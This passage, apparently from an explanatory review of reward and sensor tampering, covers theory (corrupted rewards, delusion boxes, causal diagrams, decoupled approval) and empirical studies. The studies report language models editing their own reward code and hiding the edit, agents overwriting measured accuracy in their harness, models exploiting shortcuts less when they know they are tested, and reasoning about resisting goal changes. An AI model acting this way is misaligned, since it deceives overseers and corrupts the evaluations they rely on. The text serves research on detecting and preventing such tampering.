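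Friedl and colleagues turned this argument into two theorems. They consider agents that make the best possible choice under any change to their environment, and an evaluator who rewards whichever answer seems most likely to be true. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every such agent will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, as long as the training method doesn't favor some equally capable agents over others.

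The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It proves that good feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty, but not that dishonesty is likely. It doesn't cover methods that do have a preference, for example because they examine the agent's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Christiano and colleagues consider a mismatch between the agent's variables and the developers' a central part of the problem, since a model might represent what is at every point in space without having a single variable for "the diamond is in the vault".

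Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest proposal for favouring the translator. It uses two worlds in which the camera shows the same thing, one where the diamond is safe and one where someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn that reward by basing its answer on an irrelevant difference between the worlds.

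Looking inside the model may also fail to show whether it expects a changed world or a changed sensor, if the two causes of the same prediction are too hard to tell apart. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with probabilistic tests for prime numbers. A number may pass such a test because it is prime or, rarely, because it is a composite number that the test fails to detect. Similarly, a model might predict a picture of a diamond for either of two reasons without containing any simple sign of which one applies.

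In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) added a description of the evaluator's weaknesses to each training example. In use, the model gets a description of an ideal evaluator instead. In one test, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple sum was right, and training rewarded it for agreeing with the user. Each prompt stated how strongly the evaluator favoured agreement. With accurate descriptions, the model approved wrong answers 22 per cent of the time when told that the evaluator had no such bias, compared with 48 per cent with no descriptions or shuffled ones. However, three of the nine training runs showed little benefit.

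For the robot, the descriptions might state that the evaluator sees one sensor, then two, and finally the whole room. Harris and colleagues have not tested anything like this. Their model could learn a pattern from a range of biases in training and extend it to zero bias. There may be no similar pattern that extends from two sensors to a complete view of the room.

Testing elicitation methods requires models that withhold information they have. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) introduces a public set of models trained to use a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, while denying that they know it. A second model questions them and tries to guess the fact. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained models to deliberately answer badly only when they judge that the overseer doesn't know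 the answer. Their strongest model resisted elicitation much better than earlier ones and still knew more than its overseer, which makes it a harder test. But developers trained all of these models to hide information, and a model that started hiding it without such training might store it differently.

### When the true reward can't be recovered

Designers can also ask what an agent would have to observe to work out the reward they intended. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give each state a true reward, which reflects the designers' intentions, and an observed reward, which the agent receives. A corruption function, which may differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the observed one. This model covers deliberate tampering as well as accidents, such as a cleaning robot's reward sensor short-circuiting in the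 shower and showing the maximum reward.

Suppose the robot can keep either the lamp or the torch on, and observes a reward of 1 in both cases. The lamp might really be worth 1 and the torch 0, with the torch's reward corrupt, or the reverse. The robot would observe the same thing in both worlds, however long it experimented.

Everitt and colleagues prove that this happens in general if the corruption can take any form. For every world with true rewards between 0 and 1, there is a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and a different corruption hides the change. Whatever the agent does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. They measure failure by regret, counted in true reward. Every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

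Limiting the corruption doesn't automatically help, even if the agent aims for the true reward, because it may lack the information to identify that reward. Everitt and colleagues construct worlds in which at most two states are corrupt, most states are good and the agent can move anywhere in one step. The agent treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true one. After exploring, it settles on the state that seems best, but in one of the possible worlds that state is corrupt and almost worthless. With ten states that might be corrupt, the agent can lose 0.9 per step out of a possible 1.

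The agent can get the missing information by learning about one state while it is in another. Normally the robot learns the reward for using the torch only while the torch is shining into its sensor. Suppose a separate camera also photographs the room while the torch is on. The robot can then score how bright the room was by examining the photographs with the torch off, when nothing dazzles its sensor.

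Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward of every state if, for each one, at least one of two conditions holds:

- The agent can observe the state's reward from somewhere known to be free of corruption.
- The agent can observe it from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number of states that could be corrupt.

If at most one state is corrupt, the second condition requires three points of view. Say the robot scores the torch as 1 while the torch is on, 0 while everything is off, and 0 while charging in its dock. At most one of these scores can be wrong, so the true reward is 0. With only the first two scores, the robot could not tell which was wrong unless it knew its sensor worked properly with everything off.

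The proof also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that corruption depends only on where the agent is when it receives the information. If the torch had also dazzled the camera that took the photographs, all three scores could have been wrong at once. The guarantee can also be slow to take effect. In the proof, the agent moves at random, and with ten states, four actions and journeys between states of up to three steps on average, the upper limit on the expected learning time is about 49 million steps.

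These conditions make the advice about sensors more exact. A state known to be free of corruption corresponds to the trusted light meter, and the majority vote corresponds to extra sensors that fail differently. The designers have to supply the limit q, because the agent can't establish it from its observations. If an upgrade lets the agent reach new states, some of those may be corrupt too, and the old limit may no longer hold.

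### Where the sensor ends and the world begins

The sensor is physically part of the room, though the discussion so far has treated them as separate. The torch really does brighten a small piece of glass inside the room. This objection comes from work on embedded agency, which studies agents as parts of the world they act on. If an agent's sensors, memory and reward circuits are made of the same kind of matter as everything else, there is no physical distinction between changing the world and changing the sensor.

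Moving the line between sensor and world doesn't help. If the designers count everything inside the sensor's casing as the sensor, the robot can still hold the torch just outside the casing or put a mirror in front of it. If they extend the line to include the air around the sensor, opening a nearby curtain starts to look like tampering.

The best reply is that whether using the torch counts as tampering depends on what the designers meant to measure. If they wanted the room bright enough for someone to read, shining the torch into the sensor is tampering because it raises the reading without helping the reader. If they wanted to test how the sensor responds to strong light, the same act does what they wanted. Everitt and colleagues likewise define true reward by what the designers intended. They give the example of an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and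 hitting the same targets repeatedly. Nothing in the game had broken, but the designers had wanted the boat to win, and it lost every race.

This reply also distinguishes maintenance from tampering. Wiping dust off a sensor brings its reading closer to what the designers wanted to know, whereas the torch takes it further away. A literal definition would count the wiping as tampering, because it changes the reading without changing the room.

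Some cases are hard to classify because the agent changes both the world and the sensor. If the robot turns on both the lamp and the torch, the room is bright enough but the reading is still false. Roger and colleagues faced the same problem with programs that kept the diamond safe but also interfered with a check. They left these examples out when scoring detectors, because a detector of diamonds and a detector of tampering could both be useful but would disagree on them.

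If tampering is defined by what the designers intended, they have to know their intention in some detail. A robot might clip a small light to the reader's book, lighting the page but leaving the room dark. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the designers cared about the room or the reader, and they may not have considered that question before the robot acted.

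## Choosing an objective that does not reward tampering

A robot that knows exactly how it has tampered with its sensor will keep tampering with it if its objective favours the result. Suppose the designers set the reward to the sensor reading minus the cost of power, which is 5 for running the lamp and 1 for running the torch. The designers want a bright room at a low cost, so they care about the light in the room minus the same cost.

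| Action | Reading | Room light | Reward the robot receives | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Lamp | 70 | 70 | 65 | 65 |
| Torch | 70 | 40 | 69 | 39 |

A robot that understands both devices picks the torch. A robot that wrongly attributed the torch's 30 units to the sun would expect only 40 − 1 = 39 from the torch and would pick the lamp, which is the better choice. Accurate self-attribution therefore makes the robot worse at its job. Rewarding the robot only for changes it caused doesn't help, since the torch then yields 30 − 1 = 29 and the lamp 30 − 5 = 25.

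### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau put the problem in a general form. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and its surroundings and that the agent can program to replace its observations with anything it likes. They asked which of four idealised agents, all with unlimited computing power, would use it.

A reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. It may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Trying the box is worth at least P, and doing without it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), so the agent will use the box once

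P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The agent needs to be 67 per cent sure if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and 91 per cent sure if it earns 0.9. With enough exploration, the agent will reach even the higher threshold.

A goal-seeking agent wants to reach a goal once, as soon as possible, and the value of success halves with each step of delay. Its goal is a pattern of observations, which the box can fake. If faking the pattern takes 3 steps and actually reaching the goal takes 8, the box is worth using when P exceeds 2³⁻⁸, about 3 per cent.

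The prediction-seeking agent earns utility whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict. Rewarding an agent for small residuals, in the hope that it will learn to understand its own effects, creates the same problem, because the agent could tape over its light sensor, which would make the residual zero permanently.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone most of the time. It looks for observations that rule out as many theories of its surroundings as possible, and the box returns only what the agent put into it. But this objective is little use to someone who wants a lit room, because a knowledge-seeking robot would operate the lamp only while it had something to learn from it.

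Ring and Orseau argue for these conclusions but do not fully prove them. They also consider environments that can alter the agent's program. In a simple case, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because only a change to its program can lower its reward. A robot that relied on its torch for reward would have a similar reason to guard the battery.

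### Rats, drugs and an error that never cancels

Animals have faced something close to a delusion box. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats send current through them by pressing a bar. The rats soon pressed it so persistently that they neglected food and sleep (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*). Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogy to this experiment for reward-seeking agents, since in both cases an action raises the reward signal itself. The rats had to learn that their own presses brought the current, so correct attribution was part of why they kept pressing.

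Drugs may act on the reward signal in a subtler way. Many dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than the animal predicted, and respond less and less as the animal learns to predict it. They behave like a comparator for reward, with error = r − V, where r is the reward and V the value the animal has learned to expect. The neuroscientist David Redish proposed in 2004 that addictive drugs add a surge D to this error that no prediction can cancel:

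error = r − V + D, but never less than D

If r = 30, D = 10 and the animal moves V by half the error each time, V levels off at 30 for an ordinary reward. For the drug, V reaches 30 after two doses and then rises by 5 with every further dose, without limit. The floor causes this unlimited growth, because without it V would settle at 40. The electric fish's circuit would behave in much the same way if something kept its residual from ever reaching zero.

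In an effect called blocking, an animal that already knows that a light predicts food learns little about a tone later added to the light, because the food is no surprise and the error is near zero. If a drug always produces a positive error, as the theory holds, the animal should keep learning about the tone, so blocking should not occur. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007 with rats and cocaine, and found that blocking occurred. Jaffe and colleagues reported in 2014 that blocking was absent with nicotine in the rats that responded most for the drug. The simple version of the theory therefore seems wrong for cocaine, though something like it may hold for some drugs in some animals.

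### Where the agent can interfere

The torch and the electrode interfere at different points. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number, from tampering with that program's input. The torch alters the input, so it is sensor tampering in which the sensor also supplies the reward. A bug in some versions of *Super Mario* may allow a real case of tampering with the reward function. Certain sequences of moves let a player run arbitrary code, which a capable agent could in principle use to set its own score.

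The lamp robot would have the same opportunity if its casing had a dial that multiplied the reading before the cost was subtracted. Suppose the dial starts at 1 and turning it to 10 has a cost of 2. Turning the dial and doing nothing else then earns 10 × 40 − 2 = 398, far more than the robot can earn with either the lamp or the torch.

Causal influence diagrams show what an agent stands to gain from each kind of interference. They use squares for the agent's decisions, circles for other variables and diamonds for rewards, and solid arrows for causal influence. The robot's diagram contains three paths from its action to its reward:

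action → room light → reading → reward

action → sensor offset → reading → reward

action → dial setting → reward

An agent can gain reward by influencing a variable only if the variable lies on such a path. Being on the path doesn't guarantee a gain, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible. A diagram can therefore prove that an agent has nothing to gain from tampering, but not that it has something to gain. The designers want to keep the path through the room light and cut the others.

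### Judging plans by the current reward function

One remedy cuts the path through the dial. When the robot compares plans, it scores every future moment by the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who met the problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite any part of themselves. If s is the state at a future time t and θ the setting of the reward function, the agent replaces

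R(sₜ; θₜ) with R(sₜ; θ now)

No action can change the present setting, because it was fixed before the action. With the dial at 1, the plan to turn it scores 40 − 2 = 38, and the robot leaves the dial alone.

The path can return by another route if the robot takes its own future behaviour into account. Suppose the designers will turn the dial to −1 tonight because they want a dark room for a film. Tomorrow's robot would then darken the room, which today's reward function scores badly. Today's robot can foresee this:

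action → tomorrow's dial setting → tomorrow's action → room light → reward as judged today

Such a robot has a reason to lock the dial. The robot could instead plan as though it would keep pursuing today's reward function whatever happens to the dial. It then gains nothing by turning the dial or protecting it.

Everitt and colleagues compare these designs in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds to a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the function, and stepping on certain tiles changes the reward for each object. An ordinary reward-seeking agent makes both objects rewarding and collects both. The agent that foresees that its goal could change avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks. The agent that ignores this possibility walks past the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

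The guarantee for this last agent requires that the reward depend on the state of the world and not on the setting of the reward function, and that the setting affect the world only through the agent's actions. If the dial has a display that adds 30 units of light to the room when someone turns it up, turning the dial scores 70 − 2 = 68 by the current function. This beats the lamp's 65, so the robot changes its reward function. Everitt and colleagues mention a more serious case, in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. An agent that ignores changes to its reward function also does nothing to protect a good one from accidents.

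Another approach is for designers who want an agent to anticipate corrections without resisting them. The agent can treat the intended reward as unknown and the designers' feedback as evidence about it. Its only reason to influence the feedback is then to make it more informative, although that could include interrogating the designers by force. The agent never observes the intended reward, so the designers have to specify how feedback relates to it. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a real correction as uninformative.

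Alternatively, the agent can pursue the reward function the designers would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. For the lamp robot, this might mean working out where the designers would have left the dial if the robot had stood still all day. This uses the null action as a baseline for the goal itself. The robot would ignore any correction the designers made only because of something it did.

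### Rewarding what the agent believes about the world

Judging plans by the current reward function does not remove the incentive to use the torch, because that function still rewards the reading. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed computing the agent's utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its surroundings from its observations and actions, then calculates utility from the state of that model. Hibbard uses his own dogs as an example. He cannot see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are rather than what he can see. A film on television changes what he sees without changing what he believes about the dogs.

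The lamp robot would earn its estimate of the room light minus the cost. With the torch on, it subtracts the known offset and estimates 70 − 30 = 40, so the torch scores 39 and the lamp 65. Accurate attribution now works against tampering. The diagram still has a path from the sensor offset through the reading to the belief, but the robot also accounts for its own action when it forms the belief, and a correct model removes the offset. A robot that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability can't plan to raise its estimate of the room light by changing only the sensor, because its future estimates must average to what it expects now.

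Each remedy covers only one kind of tampering. The table gives the scores of four single actions under different objectives. All of the scores are for the original dial, which has no display.

| Action | Reward as received | Current reward function | Believed room light | Both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Lamp | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Torch | 69 | 69 | 39 | 39 |
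| Turn the dial to 10 | 398 | 38 | 398 | 38 |
| Best choice | Dial | Torch | Dial | Lamp |

The belief-based objective depends on the robot having the right model. As the previous section showed, a model in which the torch really brightens the room can fit every reading just as well. A robot with that model believes the room light is 70, so using the torch scores 69 again.

The reward function must also read the beliefs correctly, but beliefs in a learned model are not labeled. Hibbard suggests that designers write specifications, such as descriptions or pictures of what they care about, and match them to structures in the model once the agent has learned it. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. He supports the proposal with two worked examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

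Even if a reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, a later change to the model can make it wrong. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90 per cent sure of one state and stores this as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained version stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first version would encourage the opposite behaviour in the second. The agent can instead judge future situations with its current model, as with its current reward function, so that it has no reason to influence later models. But if the reward function misinterprets some beliefs, the agent may steer towards those beliefs. The agent's beliefs also cannot reflect progress that its observations never reveal.

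A weaker protection arises automatically when the agent relies on the same sensor that its reward function uses. A robot that navigates by its light sensor loses useful information if it dazzles that sensor. If the designers give the reward function a separate sensor, the robot can dazzle that one and still see where it is going.

### Asking about one action while taking another

Both remedies assume that the designers can control how an agent plans. Many learning agents don't plan explicitly and instead repeat whatever earned good feedback. For these agents, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes changing which action the feedback is about.

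A supervisor scores actions by how good their long-term consequences would be, and the agent learns to prefer actions with high scores. In ordinary training, the supervisor scores the action the agent has taken, so an action that corrupts the score to raise it also receives the higher score. A supervisor who approved every action in advance would prevent this, but the agent would have to wait each time. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the supervisor to score the other.

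Suppose the supervisor scores the lamp 65 and the torch 39, but the scores pass through a faulty receiver that adds 30 while the torch is on. The robot currently picks each device half the time.

| Action the supervisor scores | True score | Average received, ordinary training | Average received, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 65 | 65 | 80 |
| Torch | 39 | 69 | 54 |

In ordinary training, the torch scores 4 points higher than the lamp. With decoupling, the extra 30 points are added for half of the questions about each device, so both averages rise by 15 and the lamp still scores 26 points higher, which is the true difference. The supervisor doesn't have to know that the torch affects the receiver.

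The proof follows the same reasoning. A standard method called policy gradients changes the policy in proportion to the score d times ∇ log π(k), the direction that makes the questioned action k more likely. If the corruption adds an amount c, the average change is

E[(d + c) ∇ log π(k)] = E[d ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)]

The corruption can be averaged separately from the direction because the action that caused it was drawn independently of k. The last average is always zero because the probabilities must add up to 1, so the agent can't make every action more likely at once. On average, then, the agent learns exactly as it would from uncorrupted scores, although a single corrupted score can still push it the wrong way.

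This works only if the corruption adds the same amount regardless of the question. If the receiver instead added 60 only to the torch's scores while the torch was on, those scores would average 39 + 30 = 69 and beat the lamp's 65. If it replaced every score with a constant, the robot would learn nothing. The supervisor must also judge long-term consequences well, because the agent only picks the action with the highest immediate score.

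Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world built to study tampering. Ordinary agents learned to tamper, while decoupled ones avoided it and still did their task well. The scores came from a program that satisfied the assumption about good judgement, so the tests don't show how well the method works when fallible people give the scores. The Q-learning version also needed a correction for how often the agent asked about each action. Without it, the agent could tamper even though its questions and actions were separate.

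### Tampering and ordinary exploitation

None of this helps if the reward function rewards the wrong thing. Suppose the robot keeps the lamp on all night in an empty house. The reading is true and nobody has touched the dial, but the designers forgot to specify that the light was for people. The plan scores well under the current reward function, and also under a reward based on perfectly accurate beliefs. This is ordinary exploitation of a badly specified reward, like the boat that circled in the lagoon.

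In software, a program that recognises a test's inputs and returns the expected answers exploits a weak test, whereas an agent that deletes the test tampers with it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts such failures into four levels. Models can pad their answers with features that graders reward, such as length or flattery. They can also fabricate reasoning to support an answer, or exploit the blind spots of a particular judge. Most tampering belongs to the last level, where models alter tests, logs or the channels used to observe the models themselves.

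It isn't always clear what counts as tampering, because that depends on what the designers meant to measure. Taping a picture over a camera lens doesn't change how the camera works, but Everitt and colleagues still count it as tampering.

The distinction matters when interpreting test results, many of which concern exploitation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that deliberately included a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 per cent. The results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work, but they suggest that a model may exploit a task less when it knows someone is measuring its behaviour. That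 would make a low rate of exploitation in an obvious test hard to interpret.

### Language models that edit their own scores

The best-known early experiment on tampering is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024). It trained a language model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The model was then given a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward, which it had never been able to do in training. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 runs, about 0.14 per cent, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests to hide the edit. A version trained only to be helpful never edited the code in 100,000 runs.

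In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour. Two studies had consistent findings and covered behaviour ranging from simple gaming to direct reward tampering, but rates were low and nobody had confirmed the behaviour under natural conditions.

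Evidence about tampering now comes from agents that rewrite their own software, in runs where nobody planted an opportunity to tamper. Such an agent repeatedly edits its harness (the code that runs the model, scores it and records the results) and keeps the versions that score best. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to search the released records of five systems for edits that broke the integrity of this process. One example is two lines of code that replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before saving it.

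The auditor found at least one such edit in 18 per cent of the least affected system's iterations and 85 per cent of the most affected system's. In two systems that ran for 80 to 100 iterations, the final best agents contained an average of 5.2 and 3.5 such edits, some of which dated from the first ten iterations. These edits can accumulate without any model intending it, because selection keeps any edit that raises the recorded score, just as population-based training kept learners that made their own task easier.

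These rates are uncertain because the auditor makes mistakes. In tests with planted edits, it located 75 per cent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of harmless edits made in the same places. At that rate, a change containing ten harmless edits would produce at least one false finding 48 per cent of the time, though ordinary edits are probably easier to clear than ones designed as matched controls. The definition is also broad, since it includes missing records and wrongly attributed sources, whether or not they improved the score.

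### Models that track what the grader rewards

A model can earn high rewards without representing reward at all, but one that has learned to pursue the grader's approval has more to gain from tampering. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) defines reward-seeking by how far a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

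To change those beliefs, they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, without any safety training.

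| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before reading any documents, the later version already broke the promise about as often as in the first condition, so most of its change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The average preference for the grader's side also rose during training on 14 coding tests about neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models trained to please a known authority, and it identified the right authority each time on short programming tasks.

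A separate comparison suggests that training a model to exploit its rewards strengthens the tendency. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained this way shifted by 86. These results are still about pursuing reward, not altering it. On some tests, the o3 versions also searched for the grader or opened its code in up to a third of runs. This is closer to tampering, but reading a grading script does not change the score.

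A model may also consider how training will change it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, published by Apollo Research in October, Højmark and Newman (2026) read transcripts of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They found that the model occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its output, so a bad action now could become more likely later. It then considered this when deciding what to do, although nobody had asked it to and the tasks did not mention training or future models.

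Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. Their best guess is that it grew out of reward-seeking and metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone is testing or training it. OpenAI has reported that by the end of one training run, metagaming was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in a test. The GLM-5.3 transcripts show that update-aware reasoning occurs, but not how often it changes what the model does.

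In the examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training so that training left those goals in place. The lamp robot had a reason to lock its dial because of the same path, from a present action through a changed objective to later behaviour. An objective that ignores this path removes the reason, but only if the agent really plans by that objective. Everitt and colleagues analyse only the objective that designers give the training process, and a trained model may come to pursue a different one.
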